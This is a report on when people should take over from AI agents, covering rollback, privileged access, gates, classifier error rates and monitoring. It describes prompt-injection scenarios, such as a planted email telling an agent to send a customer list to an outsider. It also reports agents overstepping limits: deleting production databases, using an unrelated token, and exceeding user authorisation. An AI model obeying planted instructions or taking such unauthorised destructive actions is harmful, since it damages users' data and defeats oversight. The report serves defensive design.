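# When a person must take over from an AI agent: untested rollback, privileged actions and signs of prompt injection

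## What an agent does, and what it means for a person to take over

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database, a command line or an email account. Companies use agents to edit and deploy software, update records, answer customers and move money. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agents more narrowly, as systems that work without continuous human intervention towards goals the user has only partly spelled out. The Centre wrote this guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including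 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

Nobody watches every step an agent takes, so the people who run it have to decide beforehand when a person will take over the task. Pieces of a rule for this are scattered across official guidance and industry practice. Under this rule, a person takes over when there is no tested way to undo a proposed change, when the agent requests privileged access, or when there are signs that somebody has planted instructions in the material it reads.

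### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works and holds that the same loop is at the core of every AI agent. The user types a request. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the computer, and sends the resulting text (the prompt) to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Codex, a call might name the command line and give a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control goes back to the user.

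The model only produces text, which other software turns into actions, such as changing a file or querying a database. Before an action runs, a software check outside the model, here called the gate, can allow it, block it or call for a person. Such protection does not automatically cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox that limits file and network access, but it applies only to the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

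At each step, the model relies entirely on the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request, which can fill the window. Codex responds by compacting the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. After that, a condition the user set at the start may reach the model only in condensed form.

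The context window also holds instructions together with the material the agent reads. Codex gives each message in its initial prompt a role, ranked from system through developer and user to assistant, to indicate how much weight the content should have. This ranking guides the model but does not force it to comply. When a tool returns a web page or a customer's email, that text joins the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may follow any instruction in it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user.

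The loop usually runs for a short time. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the next stop lasted around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A person who approves each step can keep up with a median stretch, but keeping up with the long ones is much harder.

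### Credentials, reads and writes

To reach another system, an agent needs credentials, such as a password, key or token, to prove its identity. The privileges attached to those credentials determine how much damage a mistake can do. The service receiving a request can check that the credentials are valid, but not whether the request stems from the user's wishes, a model's error or an attacker's text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

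An agent's tool calls are either reads or writes. A read, such as a database query, brings information into the context window without changing anything outside the model. A write does change something outside the model, such as by deleting a row, sending a message or restarting a server. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that this is the difference between agents and chatbots. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the reader can discard the answer and nothing else has changed, but an agent's mistake can delete a record, and correcting the conversation does not restore it. Errors also compound, because an assumption the agent left unchecked at step two becomes the basis for every later step.

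Irreversible writes seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions, typically emails to customers. The estimate has limitations, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Claude classified the calls, the traffic came from one provider, and long software jobs with many repeated file edits weigh heavily in a sample of single calls. The figure also covers actions only individually. A change that looks reversible on paper may not be when someone has to reverse it under pressure.

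Reads carry risks even though they change nothing. A read can bring planted instructions into the agent's context window, and reading a password file gives the agent credentials it could use to make writes that nobody intended.

### An example: the maintenance agent

In an invented example, a small company sells spare parts to about 40,000 customers, and an old data import duplicated many of their records in its database. The sales manager asks a maintenance agent to remove the duplicates. The company's only developer, who looks after the database, set up the agent.

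The agent has three tools. One queries and changes the database. One is a command line on the company's server. The third reads and sends mail from the support address, so that the agent can check which of two postal addresses a customer last used. The agent has a database login, a server account without administrator rights, and a token for the mailbox. The login can read every table and can add, change and delete rows in the customer and order tables. It cannot change invoices or anyone's permissions.

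None of this is unusual, but it already goes beyond the advice of the six agencies, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider simpler solutions first for repetitive work. A short script that the developer had written and tested might do this job just as well. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian show how such a request can go wrong, citing a catalogue of failures from Microsoft's AI Red Team in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire table.

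### Approval, interruption, takeover and shutdown

Keeping a human in control of an agent can mean any of four things, and who is responsible afterwards depends on which is meant. The joint guidance tells organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but lets them decide who bears it. A workable assignment gives responsibility to whoever has the power to act.

Suppose the maintenance agent finds customer records 1184 and 2207, which belong to a mother and daughter with the same name and address. It mistakes them for one person, moves the orders from 2207 to 1184, and is about to delete 2207.

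Approval means that a person permits or refuses one proposed action while the agent stays in charge of the task. The developer sees the command that would delete record 2207 and permits it. She is now responsible for that deletion but for nothing else on the list, and the sales manager who set the task is still responsible for the task. Aalto University's course text *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which makes explicit that a person remains responsible. This works only if the person approves something specific. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises in its documentation that any standing permission should cover a specific command, parameter shape or resource. If the developer instead permits all future deletions with one click, she removes human oversight from all of them, and it becomes hard to say that she decided anything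 about record 2207.

Interruption means that a person pauses or stops a run in progress. The developer presses stop after the orders have moved and before the deletion, tells the agent to compare dates of birth as well, and lets it continue. She is responsible for her correction. The agent keeps its credentials and its place in the task, so the sales manager is still responsible for the outcome, including any misplaced orders the agent does not move back. Interruption is an ordinary part of the work. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%. The share of sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval also rose, from roughly 20% among newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. People seem to move from approving each step towards watching and stepping in.

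Takeover goes further than interruption. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, studied 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption from takeover, in which the user assumes direct control of the task environment or of steps in the agent's workflow. A safety rule needs a stricter definition: the agent loses the power to act on the task, and a named person becomes responsible for it. The developer withdraws the agent's database login and tells the sales manager that the job is now hers. She is now responsible for the rest of the list and for repairing record 2207, which is still there without its orders, although she did not cause the problem. Her control depends on the agent having stopped, and Feng and colleagues note that a system must also handle actions already under way, either by aborting them or by finishing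 the current step.

A shutdown ends the agent's process and stops every task it was working on. Mother and daughter are worse off than under a takeover, because the orders are in the wrong place and nobody has the job of moving them. Whoever ordered the shutdown is responsible for that decision, but a shutdown does not by itself make anyone responsible for the unfinished work. A takeover may include a shutdown, but if the agent is only shut down, the company still has to name a person to take responsibility for that work.

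Takeovers seem uncommon compared with interruptions. Claude sorted Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% they found the agent slow or excessive. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. So perhaps one interruption in seven ended with a person doing the work, mostly for routine tasks such as testing or deploying code by hand.

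*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, includes a mode in which an expert watches the agent and takes over on seeing a critical error, a serious deviation or a potentially irreversible action. The expert makes the correction and immediately returns control to the agent. Returning control immediately works for a drawing in a virtual machine that the researchers can reset at will. It would work less well for the maintenance agent if the person had taken over because the agent had begun to follow a stranger's instructions. In the benchmark's other mode, the agent requests help with a step, which is closer to approval than to takeover because the agent keeps the task. The benchmark's agents rarely requested help when they were uncertain, whereas Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The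 settings differ too much to draw a conclusion from this comparison, but a rule for takeover should not depend on the agent asking for help.

### The three conditions

A person must take over when a change has no tested rollback, because an error could not be repaired. A tested rollback is a way of restoring the earlier state that somebody has carried out successfully on a comparable system within a known time. A person must also take over for a privileged action, which uses or changes special authority, because an error could widen the agent's own power. The third condition is an injection indicator, an observable sign that prompt injection may have happened, since the agent may then no longer be working for its user.

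In the course of its task the maintenance agent could run into any of them:

- Having compiled a list of 1,900 supposed duplicates, it proposes to delete them all with one command. The database is set to remove a customer's orders together with the customer. A backup runs every night, and nobody at the company has ever restored one.
- The database refuses to delete customers who have invoices. The agent proposes a command that takes the administrator's password from a settings file on the server and uses it to give its own login full rights over the invoices table.
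- While checking addresses in the support mailbox, the agent reads a message which tells any automated assistant to send the customer list to an outside address, so that the duplicates can be "verified". Its next proposed action is an email to that address with the list attached.

In all three cases the harness holds a tool call that it has not yet run.

A non-exhaustive search found no single standard that states the three conditions as one rule. The joint guidance has elements of each in separate lists. It calls for human approval before an agent deletes critical records, a ban on agents changing their own privileges, and filters against prompt injection. It does not combine these into a rule for takeover, and for deletion it calls only for approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have a rule for pausing before the next tool call, with three triggers: missing information, a state the agent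 cannot confirm and a missing authorisation. These overlap only partly with the conditions here. A combined rule may exist in one of the larger catalogues, such as OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a community-driven collection of testable security requirements. The six agencies describe the relevant standards as immature, and for now a company that wants the rule will probably have to write it itself.

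## How the decision to stop is made and enforced

A company that writes its own takeover rule has to put it at the gate between the model's tool call and the tool, where the agent cannot get around it.

### The gate, step by step

Computer security has long called such a gate a reference monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one for agents. When the agent attempts an action, the monitor sends a description of it, including the type of action and the arguments for the tool, to a policy engine, a separate program that applies written rules. The monitor passes the action to the tool only if the engine allows it. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action and the agent receives a denial message. The monitor can also attach a credential to a web request when releasing it, so that the agent never holds the credential and cannot use it in requests that bypass the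 monitor.

The takeover rule needs a further outcome, in which the gate calls a person, and it needs facts about each action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. People can do most of this in advance for kinds of action, so that the gate only has to recognise which kind it is holding. For the maintenance agent at the spare-parts company, the developer might write down the following:

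| Proposed action | Impact of an error | Likelihood of error | Way back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read two customer records | Low | Low | Nothing to restore | Run |
| Correct one postcode | Low | Low | Developer has restored old values in a trial | Run |
| Correct one postcode during the nightly backup | Low | Low | Same as above | Block, because policy forbids writes at that time |
| Move orders between two customers | High | High, since relatives share names and addresses | Developer has reversed such moves in a trial | Ask a person |
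| Delete 1,900 customers | High | High | Backup that nobody has ever restored | Takeover |
| Read the administrator's password | High | Unknown | None | Takeover, because the action is privileged |

The likelihoods should come from a check of the agent's past work, such as 200 merges that somebody compared by hand, and not from how confident the agent sounds. With these facts in place, the decision itself is short:

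```
# Every check returns YES, NO or UNKNOWN.
# The agent's own account of its action does not count as evidence.

decide(action):
    if injection_indicator(action) != NO:      return TAKEOVER
    if privileged(action) != NO:               return TAKEOVER
    if is_write(action) != NO
       and tested_rollback(action) != YES:     return TAKEOVER

    if forbidden(action) != NO:                return BLOCK
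    if low_impact(action) != YES
       or error_unlikely(action) != YES:       return ASK_PERSON
    return RUN
```

ASK_PERSON requires a person's approval but leaves the task with the agent, while TAKEOVER ends the agent's power to act. The takeover checks come first because a blocked agent can still try something else. That is harmless if the agent merely chose the wrong time for a correction, but dangerous if an attacker's text is steering it.

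Any check can return UNKNOWN, and if one does, the gate stops the action. For example, nobody knows whether the company's untested backup works, so the gate treats it as if it does not. The joint guidance recommends the same default, with agents stopping and escalating to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios. The default must also cover failures of the gate itself, so that nothing runs if the gate crashes or gets no answer from the policy engine. A new agent will stop often under this rule. The remedy is to supply the missing facts, for instance by testing a restore, without changing the default.

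The gate has to repeat the checks for every action. The six agencies describe a hypothetical customer support agent that relies on cached authorisation decisions. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still call account functions that should have required a fresh check.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses a similar rule as a formula. The agent escalates if its probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds a budget for autonomous spending. The formula has no separate term for privileged access or prompt injection, and it does not cover cases where the probability of success is unknown.

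Taken literally, the rollback check in the pseudocode would stop an agent before every email, because nobody can reliably recall a sent email. A company whose agent routinely emails customers would have to state in its policy for which messages, if any, a follow-up correction counts as a rollback.

### What the gate can see

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that where a check is placed determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. When the maintenance agent proposes to delete customers, a gate that reads only the command's text cannot detect that their orders would be deleted too, because the command doesn't mention them.

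*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a software development command that normally removes temporary files. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what the command does. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

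A gate called Caper evaluates an agent's command by its effects. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate language model compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

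Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command called a tool that destroyed a file. Without any approval step, 71.6% of runs ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under Caper. Each task also had a harmless version that used the same command. An approver model that read the whole conversation but had no record of effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, compared with 1.0% when it had the record. The record also made the gate safer. Caper cannot undo an email or a payment once it has left the sandbox, and the tests did not include attackers who had adapted to Caper, for instance by writing a tool that does no harm until the trial run is over.

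The spare-parts company could do something similar with a simpler system. Most databases can carry out a deletion provisionally and then cancel it. The gate could count the rows that disappear from each table during the provisional deletion, which would reveal the missing orders before the deletion became permanent.

A gate can block some of an agent's actions without making the agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short pieces of ordinary code to check a tool's arguments and the state of a database before an action ran. On its benchmark, these checks could raise the share of tasks that agents completed, because they stopped actions that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

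### Why the agent must not decide when it needs supervision

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. One reason is that the decision depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, which the agent may be unable to estimate.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) calculates when an agent should ask a person before acting. Let *c*ₗ be the labour of asking and *c*ᵥᵥ the loss from a wrong action, measured in the same units. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the average loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*c*ᵥᵥ, so asking is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ. If a review takes the developer two minutes and repairing a wrong merge takes 40, this threshold is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. If nobody can repair the error, *c*ᵥᵥ has no clear upper limit and the threshold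 approaches 100%. This is the argument for sending a change without a tested rollback to a person, however confident the agent is.

The calculation is correct only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. An agent that overrates itself by ten percentage points will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 85%. At 85%, acting takes up six minutes of the developer's time on average, three times as much as asking.

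DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted on it. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at about 53% accuracy, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point only at 91%. After fine-tuning, one model applied the cost rule almost perfectly, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

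These were small and mid-sized models making single decisions without tools, and today's leading agents may judge themselves more accurately. Better calibration would not be enough, though, because an agent influenced by planted instructions may correctly predict whether its next action will work and still be wrong about whose wishes it is carrying out.

An agent can also go wrong when it is neither under attack nor uncertain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an incident, reported by ABC News on 10 August, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A rule that stops an agent only when it is uncertain would miss a step that the agent rates as likely to succeed.

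The joint guidance calls both for agents that stop when uncertain and for operators who decide when approval is necessary. These requirements are compatible if the agent can ask for help before the gate requires it but cannot waive a stop that the gate imposes.

### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

The developer could write the rule into the agent's standing instructions instead, with a line such as "ask before deleting customers". The model would usually follow this line, but no software would enforce it.

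In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often developers write security rules of this kind without a matching control. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. It also has built-in controls, such as deny rules, which block an action before it happens. A deny rule can enforce "never run npm publish" (the command that releases a software package) because the command is always recognisable, but no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because somebody has to judge what counts as a secret.

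Yan used a language model to identify 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. Two security practitioners checked a sample and agreed closely on which rules had a match. The search found roughly two-thirds of the eligible rules, so the percentages describe only those. Yan also didn't check whether developers had switched the controls on, so the share of rules with working enforcement could be lower. Developers get no warning that a rule is unenforced, because enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file.

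Instructions in the prompt are still worth writing. Yan cites an experiment in which removing one sentence about the scope of a task raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Lists of forbidden commands are fragile because an agent can often get the same result with a different command. The stronger measure for the spare-parts company is to remove the right to delete from the agent's database login, so that the database rejects any deletion, whatever command the agent uses.

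### What is advice and what is law

The joint guidance is advisory, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law. Besides approvals, it recommends constraints that agents cannot override and protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction comes close to a takeover, but the agencies do not say who becomes responsible for the task afterwards.

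Australia's federal government has a more specific text for its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, announced in June 2026, describes itself as best practice guidance that agencies using agents are expected to apply. Its criteria are listed under "must" and "should", but they are not legislation and do not address private companies.

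The Digital Transformation Agency requires human oversight, either "in the loop" or "on the loop". On-the-loop oversight means that the system runs autonomously while people observe and step in when necessary. The "must" items also include intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions and documented escalation pathways, and agencies must set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Approvals for high-impact tools and safeguards that prevent agents from bypassing approvals are only "should" items. An agency could apparently satisfy much of the mandatory part with an employee monitoring the system and a kill switch, which would be little help against a deletion that takes less than a second.

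The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2026), a decision record on AI tools, comes closer to the takeover rule. It warns against letting an AI system take "consequential, privileged, or hard-to-reverse action" without required human approval. This covers two of the three conditions, but the person approves the action rather than taking over from the agent.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article does not generally require people to approve each action beforehand, and it sets no test based on rollback, privileged access or prompt injection.

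Article 14 also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that removes duplicate customer records would probably fall outside it, although data protection law would still apply to the records. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Before those dates, Article 14 does not require anyone to build a gate.

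### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a gate that many people already use. When Claude Code needs permission to act, software decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design.

The first layer is a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results before they enter the agent's context window. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

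The second layer checks what the agent is about to do. Tools that cannot change anything run freely, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends any standing permissions it recognises as broad enough to run arbitrary code, because these would let commands skip the classifier.

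The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If the maintenance agent proposed to email the customer list to a stranger, such a classifier would not see the message that prompted this, but it would see that the sales manager had not asked for it. But with this material removed, if an agent cancels job 123 and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

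When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops this process and asks the user to approve actions by hand. If the run is unattended, Claude Code ends it.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Type of error | Quick judgement only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
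| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The full classifier caught 83% of the 52 overeager actions and missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate is uncertain. Even if the 52 are representative, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

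The table also shows that adding the slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. That trade-off suits a programmer whose work is under version control. A company whose agent handles irreversible changes might accept many more interruptions for fewer misses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. The August article does not update the 0.4% and 17% figures, but it adds a comparison with 1,053 human testers and an outside test of prompt injection. The classifier now receives more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and has a category of actions it should never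 approve, including sending secrets to outside services.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode independently but used another company's model as the classifier, so their results are not error rates for Anthropic's released product. They do show a limit of the design. The classifier often allowed a harmless-looking command that ran a destructive tool already in the project, since neither the user's request nor the command showed what the tool would do.

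Auto mode differs from the takeover rule mainly in what happens after a stop. A suspected injection triggers a warning and a dangerous action is blocked, but the agent keeps the task and tries again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, three attempts would give a 43% chance of at least one getting through (1 − 0.83³). This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are probably not independent: the classifier may refuse similar actions for the same reason. Even at the limit, the user is asked to approve a series of actions rather than take over the task, and an unattended run just shuts down.

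According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while unattended runs from the command line started in manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How closely to monitor an agent

A gate checks one action at a time, but a company also has to decide how much monitoring an agent needs as a whole. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends closer monitoring as the stakes rise, as actions become harder to reverse, and as the agent's "affordances" grow. These are the things its design makes possible, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

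Stakes correspond roughly to impact in the gate's classification, and reversibility appears in both. The Partnership on AI, however, judges reversibility by type of action, and counts deleting or overwriting data, sending communications and making payments as irreversible. Auto mode lets the agent overwrite project files without asking, on the grounds that version control keeps them reviewable. The takeover rule is stricter than either because it requires a tested rollback. The type of action is a sensible first guess at whether it can be reversed, but a test may show that an overwritten file is easy to recover or that a backup is useless.

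The pseudocode has no direct counterpart to affordances. The maintenance agent has only three tools, but one is a command line, where it can combine programs in ways the developer never listed. Its access to customers' personal data also puts it among the high-stakes cases. Given these factors, it needs monitoring before, during and across its actions, as well as a check on each command.

Srikumar writes in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that constraints work only against failures somebody has predicted, and adding that monitoring to a gate is meant for the rest. If the maintenance agent merged the customer records of one pair of relatives after another, each merge might look acceptable to the gate and to a person approving it. A monitor that tracked the whole run could detect that an unusual number of the merged customers had different dates of birth.

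## Changes that have no tested way back

Suppose such a monitor raises an alarm after the maintenance agent has merged 300 pairs of customer records. Whether the company can restore the original records depends on what it saved before the merges and what other people have done with the merged records since.

### Exact restoration, compensation and final effects

People can undo some writes exactly and can only compensate for others, and some writes are final. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, calls an action *a* reversible if doing a second action *a*⁻¹ afterwards returns the outside world to its earlier state. Changing a postcode is reversible if somebody kept the old one. The definition doesn't account for what happens between the two actions, such as customers placing orders or colleagues making edits.

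*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a developer can correct a wrong postcode in a database, but if a courier has already collected a parcel labelled with it, the parcel is still on its way to the wrong town.

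A write that fails these conditions may still allow a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as refunding a payment. Waghmare and Sufi count a write as compensable only if a known further action leads to a result the owner accepts, at a cost that is limited and known in advance. A refund may not meet that standard if the customer's bank has already charged her an overdraft fee.

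A final write cannot be undone or offset. If a company leaks a password, changing it stops further use but does not reverse what somebody has already done with it. The company cannot even stop further use of a leaked customer list, because it cannot change its customers' addresses.

Messages are harder to classify. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because the sender can follow it with a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Whether a message can be remedied probably depends more on its content than on the channel. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger.

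Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They labelled 62.1% as having no effect, 5.8% as restorable, 3.4% as compensable, 7.3% as hard to recover from and 21.5% as irreversible. More than half of the tools that change anything were labelled irreversible. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is much lower because it counts the calls agents made, not the tools available to them. The labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI model's proposed ratings, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved towards irreversible and six moved the other way.

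A tool's name is not enough to tell which group a write belongs to. In the same study, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It did not restore text from a richer editor in any of the three.

### How the ways back work, and where they fail

A snapshot is a copy of a file, disk or database at one moment. Restoring it undoes every later change, including those that should have stayed. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files in which a colleague had made an edit after the agent's. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time. A merge that compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a database, dropping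 a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had added later. Because the database then matched its state before the agent started, a check that only compared those two states would have passed.

Snapshots also fail when the command that deletes the original deletes them too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes one such case. Alexey Grigorev let the agent manage his websites through Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy an entire hosting setup. The agent ran the destroy command, which removed a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Version history has the same weakness if the agent can delete the only copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a case, based on one since-deleted Reddit post, in which a coding agent's cleanup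 removed 48,218 live files and the stored versions in the local Git repository. Git could still list the filenames but could not recover the contents.

A transaction log records every change to a database in order. *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, a page by the vendor DBOS, describes starting a new database from a backup and replaying the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before a deletion. This needs an intact backup, an unbroken log and somebody who knows when the damage began. It works well for a single bad command but badly for 300 wrong merges spread over a day of normal trading, because any chosen moment would keep some wrong merges or lose some good changes. The log also does not cover anything outside the database.

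A database cannot roll back a change once a tool has made it permanent. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a standard tool made each update permanent before returning its result, so a later rollback command had no effect.

Soft deletion hides data first and permanently removes it only after a delay. It protects against a mistaken deletion that someone notices within that period, provided every route to deletion has the same delay. It doesn't restore values that the agent has overwritten, and the delay can't be indefinite for personal data that the company has promised to erase.

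In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for databases, a long job divided into steps, each with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the job. STRATUS saves checkpoints and gives a separate undo agent a list of the actions to reverse.

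However, a compensating action is another write, and it can be wrong too. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a user asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need people and systems that do not depend on the agent, because the error that caused the damage also makes the agent's repair fail.

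### PocketOS and Replit

Deleted data seems to be a common form of damage. The vendor Cyera reviewed public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 137 cases of real damage to companies, 65 of them from deletion, according to РИАМО's Russian news item *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Public reports are not a representative sample, but two well-known cases show how people can misjudge whether a change can be undone.

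On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trials, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed far more.

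One call deleted the volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, and the newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. The newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

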